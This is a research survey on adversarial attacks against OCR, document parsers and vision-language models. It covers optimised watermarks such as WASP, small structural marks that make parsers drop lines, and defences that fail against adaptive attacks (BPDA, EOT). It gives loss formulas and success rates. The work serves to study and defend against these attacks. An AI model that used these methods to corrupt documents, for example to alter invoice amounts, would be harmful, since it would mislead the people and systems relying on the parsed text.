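Suppose the line "Total due 4400.00" is in a table at the bottom of an invoice. If the layout analyser misses the table, no reader receives the amount. If it labels the table as a figure, the parser may save it as a picture without transcribing it. If the box starts one digit too far to the right, the table reader can transcribe its crop correctly and still output "400.00". Each reader receives only its own crop, so it cannot detect the mistake. The Infinity-Parser2 report describes first-stage errors as difficult to recover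 from later.

*MinerU2.5* (2025) describes an open-source vision-language model that works in two stages. It finds the regions on a reduced copy of the page, then crops them from the original at full resolution and reads them. This saves computation because only the crops are processed in fine detail. *Beyond the Grid* (2026) gives the reduced copy's size as 1,036 by 1,036 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about eight times as many pixels, so the model finds regions on a much coarser image than the one it reads.

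### An attack on the vision encoder

An attack called WASP makes the vision encoder misrepresent the page, so it works against both question answering and parsing. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) described an earlier version in *Visually Legible but Adversarial* and published WASP in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* in October 2026. Unlike FAWA, which tries to make the model output a text the attacker has chosen, WASP only tries to make the model fail.

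The attack begins by printing the word "confidential" across the page many times, at an angle of 45 degrees, in black at 30% opacity. The strokes cover about 8% of the page. It then adjusts the brightness of the pixels in the strokes:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\big(x_w + 0.5\, M \odot \tanh(\omega),\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

Here $x_w$ is the page with the ordinary watermark, and $M$ is 1 on the watermark's strokes and 0 elsewhere. The attack optimises $\omega$, which holds one number per pixel. Each stroke pixel can change by up to half the range from black to white. On white paper the watermark starts at a grey level of about 179, so the attack can make a pixel as dark as 51 or as light as the paper. This limit is far larger than the 8 or 16 grey levels common in other attacks, and the watermark is meant to hide the changes.

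The encoder turns the page into $N$ visual tokens, each a vector $Z_i$. The earlier version of the attack compared every token with its value on the clean page $x$ and lowered their average similarity:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(Z_i(x'),\, Z_i(x)\big).$$

A cosine near 0 means that a token no longer resembles its clean version. Because the loss does not depend on a question, the attacker can optimise a page once and use it against any question.

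A plain average can hide a region that the attack has barely touched. Suppose a page has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them cover the line with the total. If the attack has reduced the cosine similarity of the other 980 to 0 but these 20 are still at 0.9, the average is only 0.018, although the model can probably still read the total. WASP therefore averages within groups of tokens first, then across the groups. If the 20 tokens form one of ten groups, the average becomes 0.09. WASP also gives more weight to the groups that still resemble the clean page most, which directs the attack towards them.

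For Qwen2.5-VL, the groups follow the regions that a layout model finds on the clean page. InternVL2.5 cuts the page into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole page, so its groups are the tiles and the thumbnail. The grouping raised the success rate from 87.60% to 96.81% on Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 69.69% to 71.93% on InternVL2.5. The gain may be smaller on InternVL2.5 because a tile can contain several paragraphs and some blank paper, so averaging within it can still hide a readable line.

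### Wrong answers on readable pages

These rates come from the DocVQA validation set, which has 1,285 pages and 5,349 questions. Han and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean page. The untargeted results in *Counterfeit Answers* are harder to interpret because many answers were already wrong before the attack. An attack succeeded if the new answer was wrong, irrelevant or missing. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the answers, but scores that don't depend on a judge also fell. After the attack, Qwen2.5-VL's answers exactly matched the reference for only 2% of the questions.

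Ordinary watermarks of the same shape caused errors on 4.01% of questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 8.90% for InternVL2.5, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the damage. When Han and colleagues filled the strokes with random noise as strong as WASP's changes, it did about as little harm as the plain watermark.

The table shows success rates for this control in a smaller experiment with 200 pages. In one layout the watermark covers as much text as possible, with about half of its strokes inside text blocks. In the other it avoids the text, with only 1.4% of its strokes inside text blocks.

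| Model | Position of the watermark | Ordinary | Random noise | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | over text | 4.6% | 6.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | over background | 1.4% | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| InternVL2.5 | over text | 11.7% | 11.1% | 64.1% |
| InternVL2.5 | over background | 4.1% | 3.5% | 21.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL failed almost every time, even when the watermark did not overlap the text. Its encoder lets distant parts of the page influence one another, so a change in the margin may alter how the model represents a paragraph elsewhere. InternVL2.5 splits the page into tiles and processes each one separately, which may limit the effect to the tiles that contain the watermark. Han and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and do not test it by changing either encoder.

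InternVL2.5 may be less robust than these figures suggest. The earlier version of the attack reduced its ANLS from 0.922 to 0.046, while WASP left it at 0.308. The two versions use different watermarks and optimisation settings, so the 72% success rate is not an upper limit for attackers. Larger watermarks also made the attack more successful. On InternVL2.5, the success rate rose from 23% when the watermark covered 2% of the page to 78% when it covered 10%. The wording made no clear difference, since "copyright" worked as well as "confidential".

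The attack was less effective on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. On 1,000 images, its success rate exceeded that of an ordinary watermark by 52.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 48.5 for InternVL2.5, compared with 92.8 and 63.0 points on DocVQA. Words on signs and packaging are often large, which may make them harder to disrupt with thin strokes.

Fifteen volunteers checked whether the documents were still readable. Each rated 200 different pages, a quarter of them clean, a quarter with an ordinary watermark and the rest with watermarks optimised against one of the two models. The volunteers could zoom in, and had to say whether all the original text, numbers and symbols were clearly readable. They said yes for 99.2% of the clean pages, 98.4% of those with an ordinary watermark, and 97.9% and 97.6% of those in the two attacked sets.

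This is better evidence than most studies of document attacks provide, but it relies on the volunteers' judgement. They didn't transcribe the text or answer the DocVQA questions, so text they misread without noticing would count as readable. The study also didn't ask them whether the watermark looked suspicious. The typical change within the strokes was about 31 grey levels for Qwen2.5-VL and 51 for InternVL2.5, which could make the lettering look blotchy.

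Transfer varied widely, even between models in the same family. Pages made to attack the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 caused errors on 50.1% of questions for the 2-billion-parameter version, compared with 12.1% for an ordinary watermark. Between two versions of LLaVA-1.6, the error rate was 66.3%, although an ordinary watermark caused 24.2%. Transfer from the larger to the smaller Qwen2.5-VL was much weaker, with an error rate of 17.1%, compared with 6.1% for an ordinary watermark. Between Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, the attack added only 3 to 6 percentage points in either direction.

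Even with full access to the model, the attacker has to know how large the image will be when it reaches the encoder. Limiting the longer side of the page to 1,920 pixels reduced the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 97.6% to 25.3%. When Han and colleagues optimised the watermark for several sizes at once, the success rate at the reduced size rose to 40.9%, but the watermark became less effective at the original size. InternVL2.5 was much less sensitive to resizing, with success falling only from 72.0% to 67.4%.

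### Misplaced regions or misread text?

Han and colleagues then attacked the parser MinerU2.5 on all 1,651 pages of OmniDocBench. They optimised the watermark only against the first stage, using the reduced copy of the page, and then ran the complete parser on the result. The edit distance between the extracted and the true text, where 0 is perfect, was 0.055 for clean pages, 0.064 with an ordinary watermark and 0.839 with WASP. For tables, they used TEDS, which compares tables as trees of rows and cells and gives 1 for a perfect match. The TEDS score was 0.846 for clean pages, 0.810 with an ordinary watermark and 0.167 with WASP.

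The attack also damaged formulas. Across 2,352 of them, the average score on CDM, which compares printed symbols, fell to 0.097 out of 1, and the edit distance of the LaTeX rose to 0.905. A formula that the parser never finds also gets the lowest score, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the formula reader confused one symbol with another, as pix2tex may have done in the attack by Yoshida and colleagues. On one slide from a calculus course, MinerU2.5 returned nothing, although the formulas were easy to see.

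To find out which stage was failing, Han and colleagues ran the clean and attacked versions of 200 pages through the layout stage and saved the resulting boxes and labels. They then swapped these between the two versions of each page. In one test, the parser used the boxes from the clean page to cut regions out of the attacked page. In another, it did the reverse.

| Boxes and labels from | Pixels from | Text edit distance |
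|---|---|---|
| attacked page | attacked page | 0.847 |
| clean page | attacked page | 0.072 |
| attacked page | clean page | 0.843 |

The layout stage causes nearly all of the text errors in this attack, since MinerU2.5 read the attacked pixels almost as well as clean ones when it had the right boxes, and clean pixels hardly helped when the boxes were wrong. The layout stage found no regions on 37 of the 200 pages, and its boxes covered an average of 41% of the content, down from 90%. If the parser had read that 41% perfectly, and the text were spread evenly, the edit distance would have been about 0.6. The actual distance was higher, which suggests that many of the remaining regions were also badly cut or mislabelled.

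The swap explains how this attack works, but it doesn't show that the second-stage readers are robust. The attack wasn't optimised against the full-resolution crops, so they unsurprisingly stayed readable. To change a single amount, an attacker would have to target those crops or move one box very precisely, and WASP does neither. Han and colleagues report the swap only for text, so it is unclear how well the formula reader would have done with the correct boxes.

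A program can easily detect an empty page, but a page with half its paragraphs missing may look complete. The other 163 pages are therefore the more serious problem for a company that feeds parsed documents into a search system.

Models that write the whole page in one pass have no separate layout stage to attack. Han and colleagues tried the earlier version of their attack on Qwen2.5-VL as a one-pass parser, using 1,355 pages from OmniDocBench. Its overall score fell only from 53.2 to 48.0 out of 100. On DocVQA, the same method cut its ANLS from 0.939 to 0.212. The small drop on OmniDocBench doesn't establish that reading in one pass is safer, because Qwen2.5-VL parsed even the clean pages poorly and the attack was an early version. One-pass models can also fail in other ways, such as the endless repetition that Sun and colleagues saw in their DeepSeek-OCR pilot.

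### Damage without an attacker

Ordinary watermarks can reduce performance more than they did in WASP's control tests. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) reports drops of up to 36%. Scattered marks did more harm than marks in the centre, and watermarks with words did more harm than plain shapes covering the text. The effect depends heavily on the model. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL with one of that study's layouts, which has marks in five places covering 47% of the page, its ANLS on DocVQA fell only from 0.939 to 0.923. An optimised watermark covering a sixth of that area reduced the score to 0.212.

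Layout models also tolerate ordinary watermarks fairly well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RoDLA*, applied 12 kinds of damage, each at three strengths, to a collection of almost 450,000 pages. They trained the models only on clean pages and measured how well they found and labelled regions. The score is mean average precision, which rewards boxes that have the right label and overlap the true ones, and 100 is perfect. These are the results on scientific articles, averaged over the three strengths:

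| Layout model | Clean | Watermark | Rotation | Paper fibres | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 90.2 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 24.3 | 66.2 |
| SwinDocSegmenter | 93.7 | 88.9 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 57.1 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 32.7 | 45.1 | 73.6 |
| DiT | 94.5 | 92.1 | 31.9 | 41.8 | 76.7 |
| RoDLA | 96.0 | 92.9 | 31.6 | 0.3 | 70.0 |

Four of the five models lost less than 5 points even with the strongest watermarks, which were fully opaque. Rotating the page by 5 to 15 degrees at least halved every model's score, and simulated paper fibres reduced the scores of two models to almost zero. One of these was RoDLA, which its developers had designed to be robust. The fibres affected LayoutLMv3 and DiT less, possibly because both had been pretrained on a large collection of scanned documents. A layout stage can therefore fail about as badly on a crooked or dirty scan as MinerU2.5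 did under WASP, although a person would notice that something was wrong with the scan.

RoDLA's tests vary the strength of the damage but give little information about where on the page it matters. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied this in *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (May 2026), using creases, stamps, thin lines, dots and erased patches. They tested two parsers, PP-StructureV3 and an edition of MinerU with a separate layout detector, on 1,000 pages. Most of the marks followed fixed rules, and none of the methods used gradients or repeated queries to find the most harmful change.

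The main comparison was between two kinds of small mark. One erased a patch covering 0.10% of the page. The other covered 0.11% and was placed to interfere with the page's structure, for example by crossing a line of text. On a page of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels, 0.11% is about the area of a line 2 pixels thick and 770 pixels long. A language model then answered 975 questions using only the parser's output.

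| Parser | Change to the page | Area changed | Exact answers | Answer missing from parsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU | none | 0% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| MinerU | small erased patch | 0.10% | 63.1% | 1.1% |
| MinerU | structural mark | 0.11% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| MinerU | large erased area | 16.61% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| PP-StructureV3 | none | 0% | 63.6% | 0.0% |
| PP-StructureV3 | small erased patch | 0.10% | 63.1% | 2.3% |
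| PP-StructureV3 | structural mark | 0.11% | 58.1% | 12.2% |
| PP-StructureV3 | large erased area | 16.61% | 38.4% | 39.6% |

The structural marks removed about a third as many answers as erasing a sixth of the page did, while covering about 1/150 of the area. In one typical failure, the parser skips a line and joins the text before and after it as if nothing were missing. The effect resembles WASP's on MinerU2.5 but is much smaller, and the attack needs no access to the model.

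The paper also proposes a measure of structural damage, the share of text blocks in the clean output that have no recognisable counterpart after the change. A counterpart must overlap the original block and share at least half of its text. Across 29 kinds of mark, this measure explained 73% of the variation in character errors for MinerU and 92% for PP-StructureV3, compared with only 38% and 11% for the area of the mark. Part of this advantage arises because the measure and the character error rate both compare the text of the same pairs of blocks, so a badly garbled block raises both. For PP-StructureV3, most of the relationship came from blocks that still overlapped the original but shared less than half of its text.

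Counting the blocks a mark touches avoids this overlap. The count explained 85% of the variation in structural damage for PP-StructureV3, compared with 15% for area, but for MinerU the count explained only 28% and area explained 78%. When the researchers chose the size and appearance of the marks at random, the count was the better predictor for both parsers. It explained 61% of the variation for MinerU and 53% for PP-StructureV3, while area explained less than 5%. In the fixed set, area mainly predicted the loss of blocks that a mark directly covered.

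The researchers also tested several methods for choosing the marks. A simple rule that favoured boundaries and the gaps between blocks did about as much structural damage to PP-StructureV3 as random choice, while changing only a seventh as much of the page. A vision-language model that chose the type of mark and a placement strategy from the page image changed even less of the page, but did only about half as much damage as random choice. None of these methods could learn from the parser's response, so an attacker with repeated access could probably do more damage.

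There is less evidence on newer parsers. The researchers tested PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which uses a vision-language model, on 80 pages with 221 questions. Structural marks again destroyed more blocks than erased patches of about the same size, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. The marks also removed 2.3 percentage points more of the answers than the patches did, compared with about 12 points more for the other two parsers on the same pages. With so few questions, the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance.

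## Comparison with attacks on photograph classifiers

Most attacks on text-reading models adapt methods that researchers first developed for photograph classifiers. An attacker with full access to an undefended model of either kind can usually defeat it. Few studies run the same attack on both kinds, so it is harder to say which is more fragile.

### One attack on photographs and words

Xiaoyong Yuan and colleagues did so in 2018. Their attack, in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, tries to reduce both the squared distance $D$ from the original image and the loss $C$ on the target output. Carlini and Wagner balance two such terms by repeating the search with different weights. Yuan and colleagues let a single search adjust the weights as it runs. For photographs it minimises

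$$\frac{D}{2\lambda_1^2} + \frac{C}{\lambda_2^2} + \ln \lambda_1^2 + \ln \lambda_2^2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ change along with the pixels. For a given $D$, the best value of $\lambda_1^2$ is $D/2$. The distance then has a weight of $1/D$, so it counts for more as it shrinks. The logarithms stop the search from making both fractions vanish by choosing huge values of $\lambda$. For text, $C$ is the CTC loss, and the formula has extra terms, one of which depends on the number of slices.

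The photograph attack used 2,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and tried to make the Inception V3 classifier output a random label. The text attack used three collections of cropped words and tried to make a CRNN text reader output a common word of the same length as the original. In one example, the CRNN read "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS", which has a different letter in every position.

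| Images | Success | Average $L_2$ change | Steps | Steps when trying five weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 0.52 | 253 | 343 |
| ICDAR 2013 words | 100% | 2.15 | 480 | 1,706 |
| Street View Text words | 100% | 1.26 | 530 | 1,616 |
| IIIT 5K words | 99.96% | 2.68 | 682 | 5,055 |

The attack on words took about two to three times as many steps and needed a larger change to the image. The difference per pixel is greater still, because word images are small. Inception V3 usually takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the CRNN usually takes greyscale images of 32 by 100. If the models used these inputs, each value in a word image changed roughly 20 to 50 times as much as each value in a photograph.

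These figures don't show that text is inherently harder to attack, because the two models have different designs and losses. The attack on a photograph also had to produce only one new label, while the attack on a word could have to produce eight new letters. A small image also gives the attacker fewer pixels to spread the change over.

Yuan and colleagues looked more closely at strings of handwritten digits. They made the recognition model insert, replace or delete a digit, turning "24500" into "294500", "29500" or "2400". An attack on a photograph classifier can only replace one label with another. The alignment between image slices and digits changed only near the edited digit, and in most cases the alignment settled within 100 steps of the attack. The remaining steps mainly made the change to the image smaller, so an attacker who accepts a more visible change could stop much earlier.

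### Objects and words in one model

More recent studies avoid comparing different models by asking a single vision-language model about both objects and text. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both attack LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that uses the CLIP vision encoder. Both use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, to raise the loss on the correct answer.

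The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. Malik and colleagues used 500 images from each set, and Wang and colleagues used 1,000.

| Questions | Malik and colleagues, budget 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, everyday photographs | 75.5 → 28.4 | 76.7 → 7.7 |
| OKVQA, photographs and general knowledge | 56.3 → 11.7 | 60.6 → 1.6 |
| VizWiz, photographs taken by blind people | 43.6 → 9.8 | 38.8 → 0.1 |
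| TextVQA, text in photographs | 42.9 → 6.2 | 45.3 → 0.8 |

The gap between VQAv2 and TextVQA is weak evidence that reading is much more fragile, because VQAv2 is the exception among the datasets tested. In the test by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA kept 38% of its original accuracy on VQAv2, but only 23% on VizWiz, 21% on OKVQA and 14% on TextVQA. In the other study, accuracy fell further on VizWiz than on TextVQA. One possible reason is that the wording of many VQAv2 questions gives away the answer. A model can guess the colour of grass without the image, so altering the image has less influence, while a name on a shop sign is much harder to guess.

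Wang and colleagues reduced performance more with half the budget because they attacked the images the model still got right again at higher numerical precision. Malik and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, with several accepted answers and a budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell to zero on all four sets. In plain classification, Wang and colleagues also reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 11 sets of photographs from 76.4% to 0.0% with a budget of 2/255. Any difference in how well these undefended models resist attacks on objects and on text is therefore visible only under weaker attacks.

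A clearer difference is that training the vision encoder on adversarial examples to make it robust lowers accuracy more on questions about text in images than on general visual questions. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder from a robust ImageNet classifier, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 75.5% to 57.9% on VQAv2, but from 42.9% to 9.8% on TextVQA. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also reports relative losses of about 30% and 50% on TextVQA for two other robust encoders. Such training may teach an encoder to ignore fine detail, which matters more for reading letters than for recognizing objects.

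Robustness learned from photograph labels alone transfers poorly to reading, but the loss can be avoided. With a larger encoder trained on adversarial versions of web images and their captions, LLaVA scored 42.3% on unaltered TextVQA images and 32.1% under the 4/255 attack.

### Point by point

The table separates differences that someone has measured from those that rest on an argument.

| Point | Photograph classifier | Text reader | Basis |
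|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen output | One label has to win | Every character has to match | Argued to be harder for text; Yuan and colleagues measured almost 100% success on both |
| Any error | The label has to change | One wrong character can be enough | Argued |
| Change needed ($L_2$) | 0.52 | 1.26 to 2.68 | Measured, on different models and image sizes |
| Visibility at the same budget | Texture hides small changes | White paper reveals them | Argued |
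| Image size | Often 224 by 224 pixels | From one short line to millions of pixels | Sizes measured, effect on attacks argued |
| Help from language | None for a single label | Context can repair or invent text | Argued |
| Gradient steps | 253 | 480 to 682 | Measured, on different models and image sizes |
| Queries without gradients | Scores can reveal progress | The string may stay the same | Argued |

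Longer text makes untargeted attacks easier and targeted attacks harder. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, compared with 999 wrong labels for an ImageNet photograph, so a chosen string is a much more specific target. Targeted attacks on TrOCR failed far more often than untargeted ones. But the attack by Yuan and colleagues could replace whole words, so a long target isn't always a serious obstacle.

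The longer the text, the easier it is to claim success for an untargeted attack. Suppose a model reads each character correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will transcribe a 2,000-character page without error only 14% of the time. If any difference from the true text counts as success, an attack that changes no pixels would "succeed" on the other 86% of pages. With a photograph classifier that is 99.9% accurate, the same attack would "succeed" on only 0.1% of images.

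Success on photographs is also harder to define when the model writes sentences. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks with budgets of at most 4/255 that make vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL, name a different object. The researchers asked the model four separate questions about each altered image and used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the answers. They excluded the free description from their strict success rate because it depends on which object the model presents as the main one.

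Larger images could help either the attacker or the defender. An A4 page shrunk to a height of 224 pixels would have lines of 12-point type only about 3 pixels high, so models that read whole pages need much larger images. A scan at 300 dots per inch has about 170 times as many pixels as a 224-by-224 photograph. In a nearly linear model, more pixels allow more tiny changes to add up, but only if they all affect the same decision. A letter on that scan might cover 1,200 pixels, while an object can fill all 50,176 pixels of the photograph. If a model used only the pixels near each letter to read it, the attacker would have fewer useful pixels to change. But some document encoders let distant pixels affect how a word is read, as watermarks in the margins showed on Qwen2.5-VL.

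Preprocessing matters for attacks on both photograph classifiers and document systems, but document systems add steps that a classifier lacks, such as finding lines and cropping regions. An attack on a page has to still work after these steps or exploit them.

A text-recognition model can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one, but a photograph classifier that outputs a single label has no such context. A vision-language model that describes a photograph does, so this advantage isn't specific to text recognition.

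The number of queries an attack needs may depend more on how many possible changes there are to search than on the type of feedback. The attack on cheques used confidence scores, but it had tens of thousands of pixels to search and took about 10,000 queries. The search for harmful accents took about 350 queries without any scores, using only a short list of marks.

### Shared benchmarks

Researchers who study photograph classifiers can compare their results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020. It fixes the test images and the limit on how much an attack may change them, and runs AutoAttack, a set of white-box and black-box attacks that needs no tuning. Because a model can resist AutoAttack and still fail against an attack designed for that model, the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. One model's accuracy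 was 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the leading model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack at a budget of 8/255. An ordinary model classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack. The 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 44.04% correctly under attack, so robust training has improved considerably since.

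ImageNet is harder, even with a budget of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading model has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and an accuracy of 78.80% on unaltered images, 12.2 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% under the same test procedure, using a model with a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

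In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls the leaderboard the reference benchmark, and Reznik, Sipper and colleagues took most of the robust classifiers for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) from it.

Models with high robust accuracy can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

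Recent shared tests for OCR measure something else:

- AdvOCR, from *VACoT* (2025), has 100 hand-designed questions. Its makers started with 1,241 difficult images and removed those that both Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 could read, so these two models should do poorly on it by construction.
- AdvSpot, from *ArmorOCR* (2026), uses disguised text that people can work out from its visual context. Models have to locate the text as well as read it.
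- OCR-Robust, from *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, compares 18 models under visual damage. Charts and tables suffered much more than ordinary documents, and models that were more accurate on clean images weren't always more robust.

Unlike AutoAttack, none of these tests searches for the most harmful change within a pixel budget. Researchers studying attacks on OCR still choose their own models, budgets and definitions of success, which suggests that no counterpart of RobustBench is in common use.

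### Are formulas especially vulnerable?

Yoshida and colleagues write that formula recognisers are "particularly vulnerable" because notation is complex and depends on exact positions. They make this argument before presenting their experiments, which test only formulas, with no plain text or photographs for comparison.

Results from other studies don't settle whether a formula recogniser's output is easier to change than another model's. Changing 15 pixels nearly always changed pix2tex's output, though sometimes harmlessly, while Tesseract misread about half of the words in one test after a single pixel was flipped. But the Tesseract test flipped pixels between black and white, and the changes to the formulas were probably much fainter.

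Pix2tex may be easy to disrupt because it is inaccurate even without an attack. It read fewer than a third of the formulas in one large unattacked test set correctly, and when a model only barely gets a formula right, a small disturbance is enough to make it fail. Two-dimensional structure may also contribute, since OCR-Robust found that recognition of charts and tables was fragile, but that test used ordinary visual damage and didn't compare formulas with plain text.

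Errors in formulas arguably do more harm than misspellings in prose, because they are harder to notice. But the same is true of errors in amounts and number plates.

### What a matched comparison would need

The tests on LLaVA come closest to a matched comparison between objects and text. Each study used the same model, attack and budget for both, but the images, question difficulty and accuracy before the attack differed.

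A fairer test could use photographs that each contain an object and a legible word. The model would answer one question about the object and one about the word, each with four equally plausible options. Researchers would keep only the photographs for which it answered both correctly, then attack each answer separately with the same budget, loss and number of steps. Random noise of the same size would be the control, and people would check that both the object and the word were still recognisable. Researchers would then measure the effect of a longer output by asking the model to write out the word instead of choosing it.

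For formulas, a comparison could have the same model transcribe a formula and a line of prose with similar numbers of symbols, the same print size and about the same amount of ink. The model would have to transcribe both correctly before the attack, and an error would count only if it changed the meaning. Random strings of letters and digits would be a useful third group because they have neither the predictable words of prose nor the two-dimensional layout of a formula.

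## Defences and how well they have been tested

Like the attacks, most defences for text readers come from research on photograph classifiers. A defender can clean the image before the model reads it, retrain the model or check its output. Researchers have tried all three, but often in easy tests where the attacker made the images without knowing about the defence.

### Attackers who know about the defence

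The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. For example, a company might convert every scanned invoice to black and white, which erases faint changes. An attacker who knows this would darken fewer pixels, but by enough to cross the cutoff for black. Stopping attackers who don't know about the conversion is no evidence that the company would stop those who do, and a criminal who profits from false invoices has good reason to find out how the software works.

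In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested defences on handwritten digits, including one that rounded every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes the gradient, so they optimised the image as usual and checked after each step whether its rounded version also fooled the classifier. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest change that worked.

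The attack still succeeded on every digit when rounding was used as a defence, but it became more visible. The average $L_2$ change rose from 1.38 to 3.86, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. That is like turning 15 of the 784 pixels from black to white instead of 2.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is one of two techniques now standard in adaptive attacks. It deals with defence steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The simplest approximation treats the step as if it changed nothing, and the attack in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* used a similar one for rounding.

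Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack randomised defences, such as resizing each page by a random amount. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in attacks that prepare an image for printing. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan et al., 2025) cites three earlier randomised defences whose accuracy fell to nearly 0% under EOT.

### Cleaning the image

Blurring or compressing a page takes little computation and may remove small adversarial changes. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* reports how several such steps affected its attacks on a model that recognises lines of Chinese text. The table shows how often the model still produced the attacker's text, and how often its output contained any error.

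| Cleaning step | Whole line altered: chosen text | Whole line altered: any error | Watermark altered: chosen text | Watermark altered: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 93.7% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| Average of 2 by 2 pixels | 44.3% | 62.7% | 47.5% | 51.3% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 | 51.3% | 58.9% | 48.1% | 52.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 38.6% | 69.0% | 46.2% | 55.1% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 2.5% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
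| Random specks on 2% of pixels | 4.4% | 99.4% | 3.2% | 98.1% |
| Watermark removal | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The watermark attack still succeeded on nearly half of its targets after the mild steps. The median filter and the random specks almost eliminated the attacker's chosen text, but the recogniser then misread nearly every line. These two defences would protect a company from paying a wrong amount chosen by an attacker, but not from an attacker who wants the page to be unreadable.

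Watermark removal filled in the marked area from the surrounding pixels. It required the watermark's exact location, and it also removed the letters underneath, so people couldn't read the text either.

Chen and Xu don't report how often the recogniser misread clean lines after the same steps, so it is unclear how many of these errors came from the attack. They blame the median filter for blurring the text too much. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, so a pixel ends up black only if at least five of the nine are black. A straight stroke one pixel wide fills at most three of the nine and a 2-by-2 decimal point at most four, so both disappear. Losing the decimal point would turn "4400.00" into "440000" even without an attack. In a formula, the filter could erase a thin minus sign or fraction bar.

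The attacker in these tests didn't know about the cleaning. An adaptive attacker could include the blur in the loss, because averaging pixels is differentiable. When He and colleagues included a 3-by-3 median filter in an attack on digits, the attack always succeeded, and the average change was 1.29, slightly less than without the filter. With a 5-by-5 filter, the average change was 0.61, possibly because the stronger filter leaves the digit barely recognisable even before the attack.

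Black-and-white conversion is the most promising of these simple steps for documents, since printed text is mostly black and white. But it can erase pale grey text or fill in a shaded table cell. Balkanski and colleagues also fooled Tesseract with images that were already purely black and white.

Limiting the longer side of the page to 1,920 pixels weakened the watermark attack on Qwen2.5-VL, and smaller limits weakened it further. The table below shows how often the models gave wrong answers at each limit, based on 403 questions about 96 pages. "One size" is the ordinary watermark attack, and "several sizes" is a version optimised to survive resizing.

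| Longest side | Qwen2.5-VL: plain watermark | Qwen2.5-VL: one size | Qwen2.5-VL: several sizes | InternVL2.5: plain watermark | InternVL2.5: one size | InternVL2.5: several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4.2% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 9.4% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| 1,920 pixels | 7.7% | 25.3% | 40.9% | 10.5% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| 1,600 pixels | 6.1% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 10.4% | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| 1,280 pixels | 9.1% | 16.6% | 32.9% | 10.8% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

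At 1,280 pixels, the adaptive attack doubled the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL and reversed most of the drop on InternVL2.5. It also had to work at other sizes, so an attack designed only for 1,280 pixels would probably succeed more often. The rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly on the clean page at the same size, so they exclude any it got wrong because shrinking made small print illegible. Resizing can also introduce a vulnerability, which image-scaling attacks exploit.

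JPEG compression hinders attackers who can see only the model's output, but an attacker with the model's weights could use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around it. Sun and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised preprocessing and consistency checks on the output as defences to evaluate in future work.

### TopoReformer

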